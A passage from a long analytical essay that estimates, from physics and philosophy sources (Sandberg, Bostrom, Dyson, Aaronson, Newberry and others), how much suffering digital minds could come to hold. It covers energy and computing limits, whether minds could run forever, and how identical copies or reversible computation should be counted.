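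Lloyd calculated in *Computational capacity of the universe* that the universe can have performed no more than 10^120 operations so far.

The argument from scarcity assumed that one mind-year can contain only a limited amount of suffering. Sandberg and Manheim's reasoning also supports this assumption, because a machine with finite memory has a finite number of states, so even a mind engineered for misery must have a worst one. That state could still be far worse than anything humans experience, in which case fewer mind-years would exceed all past suffering.

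The most obvious objection is that physics may be wrong. Many successful theories turned out to be false, and some undiscovered process might provide unlimited energy or storage. Sandberg and Manheim admit they cannot refute this, but they reply that new theories have mostly added restrictions. For example, relativity allows fewer kinds of motion than Newton's mechanics did, and quantum theory limits what anyone can measure. This seems a good reason to expect a finite total, but it does not guarantee one. They also acknowledge that if someone assigns any probability above zero to an outcome of infinite value, the expected value is infinite.

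Growth must also slow down. Nothing travels faster than light, so the volume a civilisation can reach grows at most with the cube of time, which exponential growth would eventually outpace. Even at the speed of light, settlers from Earth would need about 60,000 years to reach the far side of the Milky Way. For at least that long, they could draw only on our own galaxy and its nearest neighbours. The threshold shares for the reachable galaxies therefore apply only to the very distant future.

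### When scarcity stops protecting anyone

Scarcity of chips, energy and money limits digital suffering today. Matching the suffering of human history within a century would take 50 billion minds. At the estimate of 10^15 FLOP/s per mind, they would need 50 billion H100s, 1,250 times as many as exist. At 700 watts each, the chips alone would draw 35 terawatts, or 50 terawatts with servers and cooling, while the world uses about 20 terawatts of energy for all purposes. Renting them at $17,500 per mind-year would cost $875 trillion a year, nearly nine times the gross world product of $100 trillion that Sandberg and Manheim give for 2020.

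If the price of computing kept falling sevenfold every four years, the annual rent would drop to 1% of that world product in about 14 years. Energy would then become the main obstacle. Frank and Edwards expect conventional designs to reach, at best, about ten times the efficiency of the H100. With such chips, 50 billion minds would draw 5 terawatts, a quarter of present world energy use. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity would cost $4.4 trillion a year. A determined world government could pay for that, but a single company or dictator probably could not.

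The smaller the share of its computing a civilisation would devote to suffering, the more computing it would need to match the suffering of human history. If it would devote up to 1%, it could do so in a century once it could run 5 trillion minds at once. With the improved chips, that would take 500 terawatts, well within the heat limit of 1,700 terawatts. If it would devote only a millionth, it would need to run 5 × 10^16 minds. Running that many on 1,700 terawatts would leave 34 milliwatts per mind, about 3,000 times less than the improved chips use but still more than ten times the Landauer minimum. Limits on computing would therefore give some protection to a civilisation that stayed on Earth and used conventional chips, as long as it kept the share very low, but not to one whose chips came near the Landauer limit.

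The point could come much sooner if minds need less computation. Scaled up to all the world's AI chips, Shiller's projection for 2035 gives about 5 trillion digital minds. If each one counted as a human mind running at normal speed, they would match human history in a single year. This isn't a forecast, because Shiller's minds need only as much computation as a small language model and might not feel anything, but it shows how much the timing depends on the computation each mind needs.

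### Bostrom's and Newberry's estimates of future lives

Published estimates of how many people could live in the future lead to similar threshold shares, although their authors mostly had happy lives in mind. *Superintelligence 8*, an online discussion of one chapter of Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, reports his estimate that the reachable universe could support at least 10^85 computational operations, or 10^58 emulated human lives. That allows 10^27 operations per life, or about 3 × 10^17 a second for a hundred-year life, which is about 300 times the 10^15 used here. Bostrom estimated only about 10^35 lives for biological humans.

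Newberry estimates how many future people to expect after allowing for extinction and the chance that nobody settles space, whereas Bostrom estimated how many could exist. If humanity stays on Earth, lasts a million years like a typical mammal species, and keeps its population at 11 billion, there will be about 100 trillion more human lives. Newberry's overall estimate is around 10^30, mostly from futures in which people settle space, because even a small chance of such a future adds enormously to the average.

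The estimates for digital people start from energy. Newberry assumes that they can use 1% of the available sunlight or starlight and that each needs the power of a human brain. For Earth, this gives 140 trillion people at once. The paper's main text puts a brain's power at 20 watts, but the calculation divides by 12, and with 20 watts the answer would be 85 trillion. If each life lasts a century, these are the resulting threshold shares for matching human history:

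| Estimate | Digital lives | Mind-years | Threshold share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newberry, Earth | 10^18 | 10^20 | 5 × 10^-8 |
| Newberry, Solar System | 10^30 | 10^32 | 5 × 10^-20 |
| Newberry, Milky Way | 10^45 | 10^47 | 5 × 10^-35 |
| Newberry, reachable galaxies | 10^54 | 10^56 | 5 × 10^-44 |
| Bostrom's 2014 book, reachable galaxies | 10^58 | 10^60 | 5 × 10^-48 |

The two estimates for the reachable galaxies differ by a factor of 10,000, mainly because Newberry assumes that 99% of the starlight goes unused and that each mind uses far more power than the Landauer limit requires. Even on the lower estimate, future suffering would exceed all past suffering if one mind in 10^43 suffered.

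### Pessimistic assumptions

The argument from scarcity does better if minds need more computation and nobody leaves the Earth. Suppose that chips never become more than ten times as efficient as the H100, so a mind of 10^15 FLOP/s always needs 100 watts. A detailed emulation at 10^18 FLOP/s then needs 100 kilowatts, and one at 10^22 needs a gigawatt. With humans alone as the measure, the thresholds are:

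| Compute per mind | Where and for how long | Minds at once | Threshold share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^15 FLOP/s | Earth, 1,000 years | 1.7 × 10^13 | 0.03% |
| 10^18 FLOP/s | Earth, 1,000 years | 1.7 × 10^10 | 29% |
| 10^18 FLOP/s | Earth, 1 million years | 1.7 × 10^10 | 0.03% |
| 10^22 FLOP/s | Earth, 1 million years | 1.7 million | 290% (impossible) |
| 10^22 FLOP/s | Sun, 1 billion years | 4 × 10^17 | 10^-14 |

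In the second row, the scarcity of computing gives real protection, because nearly a third of all computing would have to go to suffering for a thousand years to exceed all past suffering. In the fourth row, even all the computing would not be enough. But that row is based on the assumptions that a mind needs a very detailed simulation, that chips stop improving, and that everyone stays on Earth. If some people leave Earth and the other two assumptions hold, the required share of computing falls to one in a hundred trillion.

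If past suffering includes that of animals, a civilisation that never leaves Earth would need a larger share of its computing to match it. At the Landauer limit, a million years of computing on Earth could run about 6 × 10^23 mind-years. The past total including wild vertebrates is 5 × 10^22 mind-years, so matching it would take about 8% of that computing. Including insects raises the total to nearly 7,000 times what Earth could run in that time.

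That last comparison is not quite fair, because each insect counts as a full mind while every digital mind is assumed to be as large as a human one. An insect has roughly a millionth as many neurons as a person. If insects count in full, so would simulated insects, and a machine could run about a million of them with the computation needed for one human mind. If an insect counts for a millionth of a human, the past total shrinks by the same factor. Either way, the threshold share is about 0.7%.

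Even on this fairer comparison, a million years of computing on Earth with conventional chips, at 100 watts per human mind, would fall short of the insect total by a factor of over 200. So if insects suffer, a civilisation that stayed on Earth and never improved much on today's chips could cause more suffering than all of human history but could not cause an s-risk as Sotala and Gloor define it. If the same chips were built around the Sun, a millionth of their capacity could exceed the insect total in a billion years, even if every insect counted as a full human mind.

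Newberry tests the estimates using the assumptions of an imaginary sceptic, who gives humanity a 1 in 10,000 chance of settling the Solar System and no chance of going further. The sceptic also expects only a trillionth of all resources to go to digital people, who use them a billion times as efficiently as biological people do. Newberry's model still gives an expected 10^28 lives. Multiplying the inputs gives about 10^23, of which 10^20 are digital. The model works with ranges, however, and its averages may be higher. Even 10^20 digital lives come to about 10^22 mind-years, two billion times as many as humans have lived so far.

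But that figure is an average, and nearly all of it comes from the 1 in 10,000 chance of settling the Solar System. In the much more likely case, humanity stays on Earth for a million years, and the same inputs give only about 10^11 digital lives, roughly as many as all the humans who have ever lived. At least half of those lives would have to be miserable throughout to match all past human suffering. The number of lives is this low because the inputs assume people would give digital minds only a trillionth of their resources, not because energy would run short.

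## Whether a mind could be run forever

If computing could go on forever, and any constant share of it above zero produced suffering, the total would eventually exceed all past suffering. Whether it could go on forever depends partly on what "forever" means. An infinite run never stops. An open-ended run has no set end date and continues until someone stops it. Runs are unbounded if, for any length of time, an operator could arrange a longer one, even though each would eventually stop.

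A mind could run forever and still have only a finite amount of experience. If it experienced one year in the first century, half a year in the second, and kept halving each century after that, its total experience would never exceed two years. The possible amount of suffering therefore depends on whether the mind-years add up without limit, and whether a finite supply of energy can sustain them.

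### Dyson's schedule

The physicist Freeman Dyson thought that a mind could be run forever. In *Time Without End*, Dyson (1979) assumed that a mind depends on its structure and not on what it is made of, and that a copy built to work at half the temperature would have the same experiences at half the speed. Each moment of experience would then take half the energy, because the heat that comes with a given amount of entropy is proportional to temperature. Since the copy would also run at half the speed, it would use a quarter of the power.

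A civilisation that kept cooling itself would get more and more experience from each joule, but below a certain temperature its minds would produce heat faster than they could radiate it. Dyson calculated that the most heat a given amount of matter can radiate falls with the cube of its temperature, while the heat the minds give off falls only with the square. He proposed that the minds hibernate, shutting down for part of the time while their radiators kept working.

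In a simplified version of the schedule, each time the age of the universe quadruples, the civilisation halves both its temperature and the fraction of its time it spends awake.

1. The minds run at half the speed for half as much of the time, so they gain experience at a quarter of the previous rate.
2. They use a quarter of the power while awake, and are awake half as much, so their average power falls to an eighth. The radiators can also get rid of an eighth as much heat as before, so they keep up.
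3. The new period lasts four times as long as the last one. It contains four times a quarter as much experience, which is the same amount, and uses four times an eighth as much energy, which is half.

Every period adds the same amount of experience, so the total grows without limit. The energy used halves each period, so a finite supply is enough, as in the earlier example where each mind-year took less energy than the last.

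On Dyson's own schedule, the temperature falls a little more slowly. Total experience grows with the fourth root of time, so a civilisation has to last sixteen times as long to double it. Keeping the whole human species going forever would take about 6 × 10^30 joules, less than the Sun gives off in eight hours. Divided among ten billion people, that is 6 × 10^20 joules each, about as much energy as the world now uses in a year. Dyson wanted to show that life could survive, but the same arithmetic would apply to keeping a victim alive.

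### A lowest temperature

Dyson's schedule requires a universe that cools forever. In the late 1990s astronomers found that the expansion of the universe is speeding up, which they attribute to dark energy. If the density of dark energy is constant, every observer has a horizon from beyond which nothing can ever reach them, and theory predicts that this horizon gives off faint radiation at a constant temperature. Krauss and Starkman, in *Life, The Universe, and Nothing*, pointed out that Dyson's schedule then fails, because the universe never cools below that temperature. Refrigeration would not help, for the same reason that it saves no energy on Earth. The radiation could not serve as a power source either, because cooling something enough to draw energy from it would take more energy than it supplied.

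Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017), in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, put the lowest temperature at 2.67 × 10^-30 K and expect the background radiation left over from the Big Bang to cool to it in about 1.4 trillion years. Erasing a bit would then release at least 2.6 × 10^-53 joules. At that minimum, one joule would run a mind that erases 10^18 bits a second for 10^27 years, 250 trillion times as many years as all humans have lived so far. But the minimum energy per bit would never fall further, so a mind that had to erase some minimum number of bits a year would have the fixed minimum energy use that the argument from scarcity requires.

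Krauss and Starkman also argue that the supply of energy is finite. The expansion of the universe carries away everything that gravity does not bind to our neighbourhood of galaxies. In about 150 billion years, it will have stretched the wavelength of light from anything outside that neighbourhood by a factor of 5,000. Machines built to collect energy could not keep up with the expansion, whatever they tried to gather.

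Some of their objections apply even if the universe keeps cooling. A hibernating civilisation needs an alarm clock, which uses power and will eventually break while nobody is awake to repair it. A machine of fixed size also has a gap between its lowest energy state and the next. Once the surroundings are much colder than that gap, the machine can no longer take in or give off energy, so it can't compute.

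Dyson (2001), in *Is Life Analog or Digital?*, accepted that the energy gap argument applies to digital life, which stores information in separate states. Dyson thought that analog life might escape it, for example as a cloud of charged dust grains that could expand as it cooled and so keep gaining new states. A mind on a digital computer could not escape this way. *The Beginning and the End* (2013) also cites Dyson for the point that the original scheme fails if the universe's expansion keeps accelerating.

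### If dark energy fades

The lowest temperature stays constant only if dark energy does, and astronomers are no longer sure of that. In March 2025 the DESI survey, which had mapped nearly 15 million galaxies and quasars, strengthened the case that dark energy is weakening. But the signal came from combining the map with other measurements, and a 2026 result moved part of the evidence back towards constant dark energy, according to Space Daily's *In March 2025, DESI used nearly 15 million galaxies and quasars* (2026). Lea (2026), in *Scientists study 3,000 supernovas and discover that dark energy may be evolving*, reported further evidence of change. Quanta Magazine's *What Makes Up the Cosmos?* (2026) describes another long galaxy survey whose final results also do not quite fit the standard theory.

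If dark energy weakens, the lowest temperature falls. Freese and Kinney (2002), in *The Ultimate Fate of Life in an Accelerating Universe*, calculated how fast it must fall for Dyson's scheme to work. If the universe becomes eight times as old, the temperature has to drop to less than half. In their simplest models, where dark energy thins out as space expands, it drops to an eighth, which is easily enough. In some others it falls too slowly. They also answer the objection about the energy gap by arguing that a growing horizon keeps making lower energy states available, but they call this speculative.

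Even in the favourable models, accelerating expansion puts new matter out of reach, so a civilisation could compute forever but store only a finite number of memories. Barrow and Hervik's *Indefinite Information Processing in Ever-expanding Universes* describes another possible source of endless energy in a universe that expands slightly unevenly. This source also works only if there is no constant dark energy.

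A different change in dark energy might make the universe collapse, though Schilling (2026) calls this a remote possibility in *Dark energy could be fading*. Dyson calculated that minds in a collapsing universe could not speed up enough to fit infinite experience into the time left. The omega-point theory, summarised in *The Beginning and the End*, holds that energy, memory and computing steps could all be unlimited in certain collapsing universes.

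Krauss and Starkman mention sending information into a newly created universe as a last resort. *Eternal inflation, black holes, and the future of civilizations* concludes that no civilisation can last forever and considers sending messages to later ones. A digital mind is information, so a message could in principle carry one. On present evidence, running a mind forever is unlikely but not impossible.

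### Should a civilisation wait for the cold?

A finite supply of energy might allow much more computation in a colder universe. Sandberg and colleagues use this idea to explain why astronomers see no aliens. The Landauer limit is proportional to temperature, and space will eventually be around 10^30 times colder, so a joule saved until then would erase up to 10^30 times as many bits as a joule used today. A civilisation that wanted as much computation as possible would therefore do best to gather its resources, shut down and wait. They call this aestivation, the word for sleeping through a hot summer. With the full gain, converting the Earth's mass into energy would allow more computation than converting the whole observable universe into energy would today.

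The practical gain would be smaller, because computing gives off heat, which keeps a machine warmer than its surroundings. A civilisation spread across a supercluster of galaxies and using one watt in total would settle at 2.8 × 10^-11 K. If it ran close to the lowest temperature, it would need 100 quadrillion years to radiate away the heat from a single erased bit.

Sandberg and colleagues also consider a civilisation that must finish computing within 10^33 years, before its matter decays. It would run at 7.6 × 10^-6 K, and the ordinary matter of the supercluster would supply enough energy for about 2.5 × 10^90 erasures. (The paper prints 10^80, which does not follow from its other figures.) At 10^18 erasures a second for each mind, that is nearly 10^65 mind-years.

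Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, reply that erasing bits uses up negentropy, a measure of how far a system is from its most disordered state. Landauer's formula gives an energy requirement only on the assumption that the disorder ends up as heat in the surroundings, but it could go elsewhere. For example, a machine with a million bits scrambled by errors and a million blank bits in reserve can swap each scrambled bit for a blank one. Erasing one bit of error this way uses one bit of negentropy, whether the machine is at 300 K or 3 K.

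Blank memory is the simplest kind of reserve, but a temperature difference also works. An engine running between a hot object and a cold one can power erasure until both reach the same temperature. The universe is full of such differences today. A civilisation that used them carefully, without letting heat escape into space, would lose nothing by starting now instead of waiting.

Waiting pays only once a civilisation controls all the matter it can reach and has used up every difference within it. The one difference left is then between its own matter and the colder sky. In the model that Bennett and colleagues use, the number of bits that matter at temperature M can erase under a sky at temperature S is proportional to

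M/S − 1 − ln(M/S)

Matter at 300 K yields 94 units of erasure if its owner uses it while the sky is at 3 K, and 9,990 units if the owner waits until the sky has cooled to 0.03 K. An owner who takes the 94 units at once, and then uses each tiny new temperature difference between the matter and the sky as soon as it appears, gets almost nothing more.

The rebuttal seems right about the thermodynamics, although Bennett and colleagues warn that a more realistic model of the expanding universe might undermine both arguments. The rebuttal removes the reason for delay without making the eventual total of computation much smaller, since a civilisation could compute now and still save whatever is left until the universe is colder. Anyone who wanted to run enormous numbers of suffering minds would therefore have little physical reason to wait a trillion years.

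### Running out of states

Even with unlimited energy, a deterministic machine with a fixed amount of memory would eventually repeat itself. A memory of n bits has 2^n possible states, so three bits have eight. Each state leads to exactly one next state. After at most eight steps, a three-bit machine must return to a state it has already been in, and it will then repeat the same loop for as long as it runs. The same is true of a computer that holds a mind and the whole of its simulated world.

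Random events or outside input could break the loop, because the same state could then be followed by different states. But a machine with n bits of memory would still have only 2^n states, so it would keep returning to some of them in a varying order. Adding memory increases the number of possible states, but Sandberg and colleagues estimate that the matter in a supercluster could store only about 10^69 bits.

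In practice, a mind would run out of energy long before it ran out of states. The spiking-neuron emulation described earlier takes up 8,000 terabytes of memory, or 6.4 × 10^16 bits. Its number of possible states has about 19 quadrillion digits, while the number of years until the largest black holes evaporate has about a hundred digits.

An operator could deliberately make a much shorter loop by resetting the mind every hour. Krauss and Starkman's argument is weakest against this case. They conclude that no finite system can have new thoughts forever. They allow that some existence, "even nirvana", might continue if the system never had to reset its memory, but they decline to call it life. An endless loop could equally be one of suffering. But even on a reversible computer, correcting errors would eventually use up the energy supply.

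### Decay and repair

The matter that a computer is made of will not last forever either. Dyson and Sandberg and colleagues give rough dates for the main stages of its decay:

| Event | Years from now |
|---|---|
| The longest-lived stars burn out and cool | 10^14 |
| Most stars have drifted out of their galaxies | 10^19 |
| Protons decay, if they decay at all | 10^34 or later |
| Atoms in solid objects wander as if in a liquid | 10^65 |
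| The largest black holes evaporate | 10^100 |

Krauss and Starkman estimate that the physical limit on a civilisation's lifetime is more than 10^50 to 10^100 years, but think the death of stars or the decay of matter may become a constraint sooner.

Hardware fails long before physical limits on computation would stop a mind from running. If a chip lasts five years, running one mind for a million years takes 200,000 generations of chips, along with factories to make them. Accidents are also a threat. If a mind has only one copy, with a 1% chance of being destroyed each century, it has a 37% chance of lasting 10,000 years and about a 1 in 23,000 chance of lasting 100,000.

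Backups reduce this risk, and few are needed. Sandberg and Armstrong (2012) proved in *Indefinite survival through backup copies* that a mind can have a chance of lasting forever if the number of copies grows with the logarithm of time. Suppose the owner keeps one copy for the first nine centuries, two until the 99th, three until the 999th, and so on, always replacing a lost copy from a surviving one. If accidents destroy copies independently, the chance that at least one survives forever is about 90%. After a trillion years the owner would need only 11 copies.

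But accidents are not always independent. Sandberg and Armstrong expect the main danger to come from events that affect every copy at once, such as a fault in the system that replaces them. The decay of matter is the ultimate danger of this kind. A suffering mind could also end for a more ordinary reason, if whoever owns all the copies decides to stop running them or runs out of money.

### An owner who keeps paying

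A fairly small sum would pay to run a mind forever if investments kept growing or computing kept getting cheaper, but neither trend could last for millions of years. The cheapest mind considered earlier would cost $17,500 a year in rent. An endowment of $875,000 earning 2% above inflation would cover that forever. If computing kept getting seven times cheaper every four years, $45,000 would cover all future rent, because the yearly bills would shrink fast enough to have a finite sum. But investments cannot keep growing once the economy has used all the resources within reach, and the price of computing cannot fall below the cost of the hardware and energy it needs.

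Institutions are likely to fail first. The Japanese temple builder Kongo Gumi, one of the oldest companies on record, lost its independence to debt in 2006 after more than 1,400 years. An institution with a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing each year would have about a 1 in 22,000 chance of lasting 10,000 years. To have an even chance of lasting a billion years, it would need a yearly risk of about 1 in 1.4 billion, far lower than any human institution has achieved.

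An automated system might do better. It would not age or lose interest, and it could keep many copies of its instructions, compare them regularly and correct any that had changed. Sandberg and colleagues imagine such machines guarding a sleeping civilisation's resources for eons. Such a system could keep a mind running after everyone who wanted this had died. But a mistake in the original instructions would be in every copy, and nobody has yet built a machine that can replace all of its own parts. We have no experience that would justify confidence that a system could run unattended for a thousand years, let alone a billion.

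Outsiders might also intervene. Sandberg and colleagues note that a civilisation that cared only about reducing suffering would have a reason to attack one that planned to maintain a lot of it. But if dark energy stays constant, in roughly 100 billion years the expansion of the universe will have cut off each cluster of galaxies from the others, and civilisations in one cluster could no longer intervene in another.

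Physics therefore probably rules out infinite suffering. If dark energy is constant, physics also rules out unbounded runs, because the energy within reach limits the total number of mind-years. Open-ended runs remain possible and could be extremely long. One mind running at ordinary speed would take 5 trillion years to live as many years as all humans have lived so far, and some stars should still be shining by then.

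## Whether more computation means more suffering

The totals so far come from multiplying the number of minds by the years each one runs. This assumes that running the same computation twice causes twice as much suffering. Shiller points out that counting basic operations avoids having to say where one digital mind ends and the next begins, but leaves open what a given number of operations means. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), a paper on assessing consciousness in AI, credits the philosopher David Chalmers with drawing attention to the related question of how many subjects a single AI system supports.

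### Two brains in the same state

Suppose an operator runs a mind in severe pain and then starts an identical run on a second machine. In *Quantity of experience*, Bostrom (2006) uses "Duplication" for the view that there are now two painful experiences, and "Unification" for the view that there is still only one, which both machines now produce.

Bostrom argues for Duplication mainly from the consequences of denying it. Under Unification, copying a brain in agony would add no agony, so the pain would be no reason not to copy it. The universe may also be infinite, in which case chance alone would produce every possible human brain state somewhere. Under Unification, nobody could then cause any pain, because each pain would already exist elsewhere. Whether your brain produced any experience would depend on what happened in distant galaxies. It might start producing experience at 10:32 tonight,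 when it reached a state that had never occurred before, and stop at 10:34.

The only explicit opinion Bostrom found in the literature favoured Unification. The philosopher Arnold Zuboff imagined two identical brains at opposite ends of an operating table. A surgeon swaps matching pieces until each brain lies where the other was. The person does not cross the table at any step, so Zuboff concludes that the person was at both ends all along. Bostrom answers that there were two streams of experience throughout, and that it makes no difference whether we say the brains changed places or exchanged their matter.

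Bostrom shows that Unification has implications that are hard to accept, but this does not prove it false. In an infinite universe, however, anyone who used Unification to excuse copying a victim would also have to excuse ordinary torture.

### The view that extra copies add little

Someone could accept that there are two experiences and still think the second hardly matters. In *The Moral Status of Independent Identical Copies*, Wei Dai imagines that we all live in a simulation, that 100 identical copies of it exist, and that the organisation running them is short of money. It can keep one copy for certain, or accept a 1% chance of keeping all 100 and a 99% chance of losing them all. Either option leaves one copy running on average. Dai prefers the certain one because of an intuition that extra copies add little as long as one survives.

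A commenter replied that the two options look about equal if someone else has already guaranteed another 50 copies. This suggests that the intuition is about making sure somebody survives. The equivalent choice about suffering is between stopping 99 of 100 identical tortures for certain and a 99% chance of stopping them all. If extra copies add nothing, then stopping 99 of the 100 achieves nothing and the gamble is far better, which is much harder to believe.

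Yoshizawa and Kanai (2026), in *Functional Selves and AI Welfare*, take a position in between. They treat each running copy of a self as a separate candidate for moral concern, but hold that copies with the same memories, beliefs and goals have the same interests. A thousand copies of a prisoner would be a thousand subjects with one shared interest in getting out. This view seems more natural if welfare consists in getting what one wants than if it consists in how one feels.

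Tomasik (2016), in *How the Simulation Argument Dampens Future Fanaticism*, rejects the discount on copies. He repeats Bostrom's point about an infinite universe and adds that what counts as a duplicate is a matter of opinion, since two laptops running the same program are different pieces of matter in different places. He also expects most copies to differ slightly in practice, for instance in whether a particular neuron fires, but concedes that someone who discounts exact copies might also discount near copies.

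Running exact copies requires controlled conditions. In the thought experiment in Kent's *Replication Ethics* (2017), the computer has no contact with the outside world, runs deterministically and uses the same string of random numbers each time. Kent also points out that with many emulations of one person, engineers would have to optimise the software only once, which adds to the saving on brain scans. Giving less weight to the suffering of copies would therefore most strongly discount the suffering that is cheapest to produce.

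Running the same hour of suffering a trillion times would cost $2 trillion at $2 an hour, the H100 rent used earlier. If every run counts, the total is 114 million mind-years of suffering. If exact repeats add nothing, all the suffering occurs in the first run, which costs $2. But the operator could make every run different by varying 40 bits, which have about a trillion combinations and could set, for example, the pattern on a simulated wall. Only someone who also discounted near copies would then consider the total small.

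*(I am confused about) Non-linear utilitarian scaling*, a forum post, considers a rule under which total suffering grows in proportion to the number of minds if they are all different, more slowly if they are very similar, and not at all if they are identical. The post raises the concern that this would conflict with ordinary reasoning about probability, in which an outcome in 99 of 100 possible worlds should count 99 times as much as an outcome in one.

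The rule for counting copies could make a large difference. If N near copies of one year of suffering count as √N years, matching the 5 trillion mind-years of human history with copies of a single person would take 2.5 × 10^25 mind-years. That is about 40 times as many as Earth could run in a million years at the Landauer limit, so a civilisation that stayed on Earth could not reach the total in that time. But using scans of a million different people, each copied equally often, would reduce the requirement to 2.5 × 10^19 mind-years, or 0.004% of what Earth could run in the same period.

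### Splitting one machine into two

If copying a mind doubles the experience, when does the second experience begin? Bostrom imagines a computer made of copper wires. Someone slides a thin sheet of insulation lengthwise through every wire, splits every memory cell and logic gate the same way, and then pulls the two halves of the computer apart. Before the insulation goes in, if something blocked one half of a wire, the current would flow through the other half. Afterwards, each half of the computer responds only to its own inputs. Pulling the halves apart only moves two machines that already work independently, so the second experience must begin when the insulation goes in.

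On this account, a thicker wire does not produce more experience, so the physical size of the machine does not matter in itself. But an operator could double the suffering by using insulation to split a circuit into two independent ones. This would apparently take no extra energy, since the strength of the current plays no part in the computation. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) includes this "slicing problem" in its classification of objections to digital consciousness because some people find the result hard to believe. It also mentions a puzzle about whether two minds that take turns on one processor would have separate or blended experiences.

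Someone who thinks that insulation cannot create a second mind might suppose that experience grows with the energy involved, so that more efficient minds suffer less. If a brain's 20 watts were the standard, a mind running on 3 milliwatts would count for about a seven-thousandth of a person. More efficient machines would then not lower the threshold share, the fraction of computing that would match all past suffering. For the Sun, the share would be 3 × 10^-22 instead of 4 × 10^-26. However, nobody has a good explanation of why using more energy for the same computation would increase suffering.

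A builder could also insulate the machine gradually, one region at a time. A part of the experience then doubles once the insulated region is large enough to have produced that part alone. Doubling a single logic gate adds nothing, because a gate is too simple to feel. If the builder instead uses leaky insulation throughout, which lets signals across at random, Bostrom thinks the amount of experience can lie anywhere between one and two. Likewise, a machine made of unreliable parts that happened to get every step right might produce 0.85 of an experience. If that experience were pain, it would feel exactly the same as a whole one. There would be less pain only in the sense that there is less when one person has a headache than when two people do.

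Partial separation could matter in practice, because repeating a computation is an ordinary precaution against errors. In *Could a Quantum Computer Have Subjective Experience?*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson asks about a computer that simulates a brain three times and takes a majority vote. On Bostrom's account, voting after every gate would leave one mind, while comparing three complete runs at the end would leave three, which could triple the suffering.

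Tomasik (2015), in *Fuzzy, Nested Minds Problematize Utilitarian Aggregation*, doubts that minds can be counted precisely, because they blur into one another and a large mind may contain many smaller conscious ones. He still counts the most obvious individuals, since none of the alternatives he considered seemed promising. If he is right about nesting, one emulation might contain more than one sufferer, and the earlier totals would be too low.

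### Runs that the machine undoes

Aaronson asks what a simulated brain would experience during uncomputing, when a reversible computer runs backward to clear its memory. The brain might have the same experiences a second time, or in reverse. Or there might be no experience at all, since the two runs together return the machine to its starting state.

Every state in the backward run, including the mind's memories, also occurs in the forward run, so the mind could never notice that it was running backwards. The mind would feel the hour again if experience depends only on the machine's states, but perhaps not if experience depends on earlier thoughts causing later ones.

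The total amount of suffering depends heavily on whether the mind feels every pass of a repeated computation. Simple uncomputing runs everything twice, and the method with 11 checkpoints runs each segment about 58 times on average, with half of those runs going backwards. If the mind felt every pass, one completed hour of torture under the checkpoint method would contain about 58 hours of pain.

Aaronson explores a view on which a perfectly reversible computer would contain no suffering. He suggests that a conscious system must, as part of how it works, continually amplify microscopic fluctuations into irreversible, large-scale records. This happens through decoherence, in which a quantum system loses information to its surroundings. A perfectly reversible computer leaves no such records, so on this view it would feel nothing, even if the person it simulated pleaded for mercy. Aaronson adds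 that if an operator can run a torture backwards and so "untorture" the victim, it is unclear what harm remains.

He does not claim to know that the view is true, but it is attractive because it would settle several puzzles at once. In one, a computer simulates a brain entirely in encrypted form, and the only decryption key is in another galaxy. To everyone here, the machine seems to be shuffling random strings, but if the right computation is enough for consciousness, the simulated brain is conscious.

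If Aaronson is right, minds run on reversible computers with almost no energy may be unable to suffer. Each mind-year would again need a minimum amount of energy, which depends on how many irreversible events a mind requires. If it requires about 10^18 a second, the rate at which an ordinary machine erases bits, the minimum is the 3 milliwatts calculated earlier, and the threshold shares at the Landauer limit stay the same. If a mind must give off as much heat as a brain does, those shares rise 7,000-fold.

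The view may also rule out consciousness in ordinary computers, even ones that give off a lot of heat. Aaronson suspects that a conscious system cannot have a "clean digital abstraction layer", meaning a description that an outsider could copy without destroying the system and then use to predict what it does. A program running on a chip normally has one. If he is right, most digital minds would feel nothing, so the price of running them would not affect how much suffering there is.

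Aaronson's readers raised several objections. One asked whether a single photon escaping from a reversible computer would make it conscious. Aaronson replied that one photon carries away too little information to matter, but he did not say how much would be enough. Another reader imagined two simulated people talking in a sealed box and could not see how their experience would differ from that of real people talking. An outsider might then get a button that warms the pair's room by ten degrees, and later a microphone. Each addition connects the pair a little more closely to the outside world, but there is no obvious point at which they would begin to feel.

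A further objection is that if a reflecting boundary enclosed the whole solar system, every process inside would eventually reverse, so nobody inside would be conscious. Aaronson answers that in our universe, records of what we do escape towards the cosmic horizon at the speed of light. He accepts that finding out for certain whether something is conscious might require looking billions of years ahead. He also accepted, in discussion, that undoing every physical trace of an atrocity would mean it had never happened, though this would require running history backwards.

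This dependence on the future is the hardest part of the view to accept. A mind goes through the same steps in the forward run whether or not the operator later reverses them, so it is hard to see how a decision made next week could determine whether the mind is in pain now.

### Pain per joule

Human-like minds may not be the most efficient way to produce suffering. Shulman (2012), in *Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient?*, considers hardware built to produce as much pleasure or as much pain as possible from each joule. He calls these hedonium and dolorium, and expects them by default to be equally efficient, "by symmetry". He suggests that pain may seem stronger to us because of evolution. A deadly injury reduces an animal's expected offspring far more than a single mating increases them, so the worst pains may exceed the best pleasures, but an engineer would not have to reproduce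 that imbalance.

Knutsson (2017) replies that nobody has said what a unit of pleasure or pain is. We would likewise want to define units of fear and pride before asking which a joule could produce more of. One proposed unit is the smallest difference a subject can notice. But a machine built to maximize the number of noticeable differences might not suffer severely, and would seem to have met the target only by exploiting how the unit was defined. Knutsson also separates the energy needed to run such hardware from the difficulty of building it. Even if dolorium and hedonium were equally efficient, dolorium might be easier or cheaper to make.

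Magnus Vinding questions the symmetry between pleasure and pain in the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to the “evolutionary asymmetry objection” against suffering-focused ethics*. On an Epicurean view, the greatest pleasure is the absence of all pain, so no engineer could build a pleasure to match the worst agony. Vinding adds that intense suffering seems to have helped animals compete, so designers might give strong pains to future minds that also have to compete. Even if the greatest pleasure were as intense as the worst pain, it would not follow that the pleasure could make up for the pain.

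Knutsson's objection seems right about exact comparisons, but it does not rule out a designed mind that suffers more per joule than a human one. That possibility matters more for the total amount of suffering than whether pain and pleasure are equal. No one has a reliable estimate of the difference, but small minds give a rough idea. Tomasik multiplies a mind's sentience by the intensity and duration of what it feels, and in an illustration gives a fly a hundredth of a human's sentience. An insect has about a millionth as many neurons as a person. If computation is proportional to neurons, and intensity and duration are equal, a machine would cause 10,000 times as much suffering by running flies as by running people.

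### Intensity and felt time

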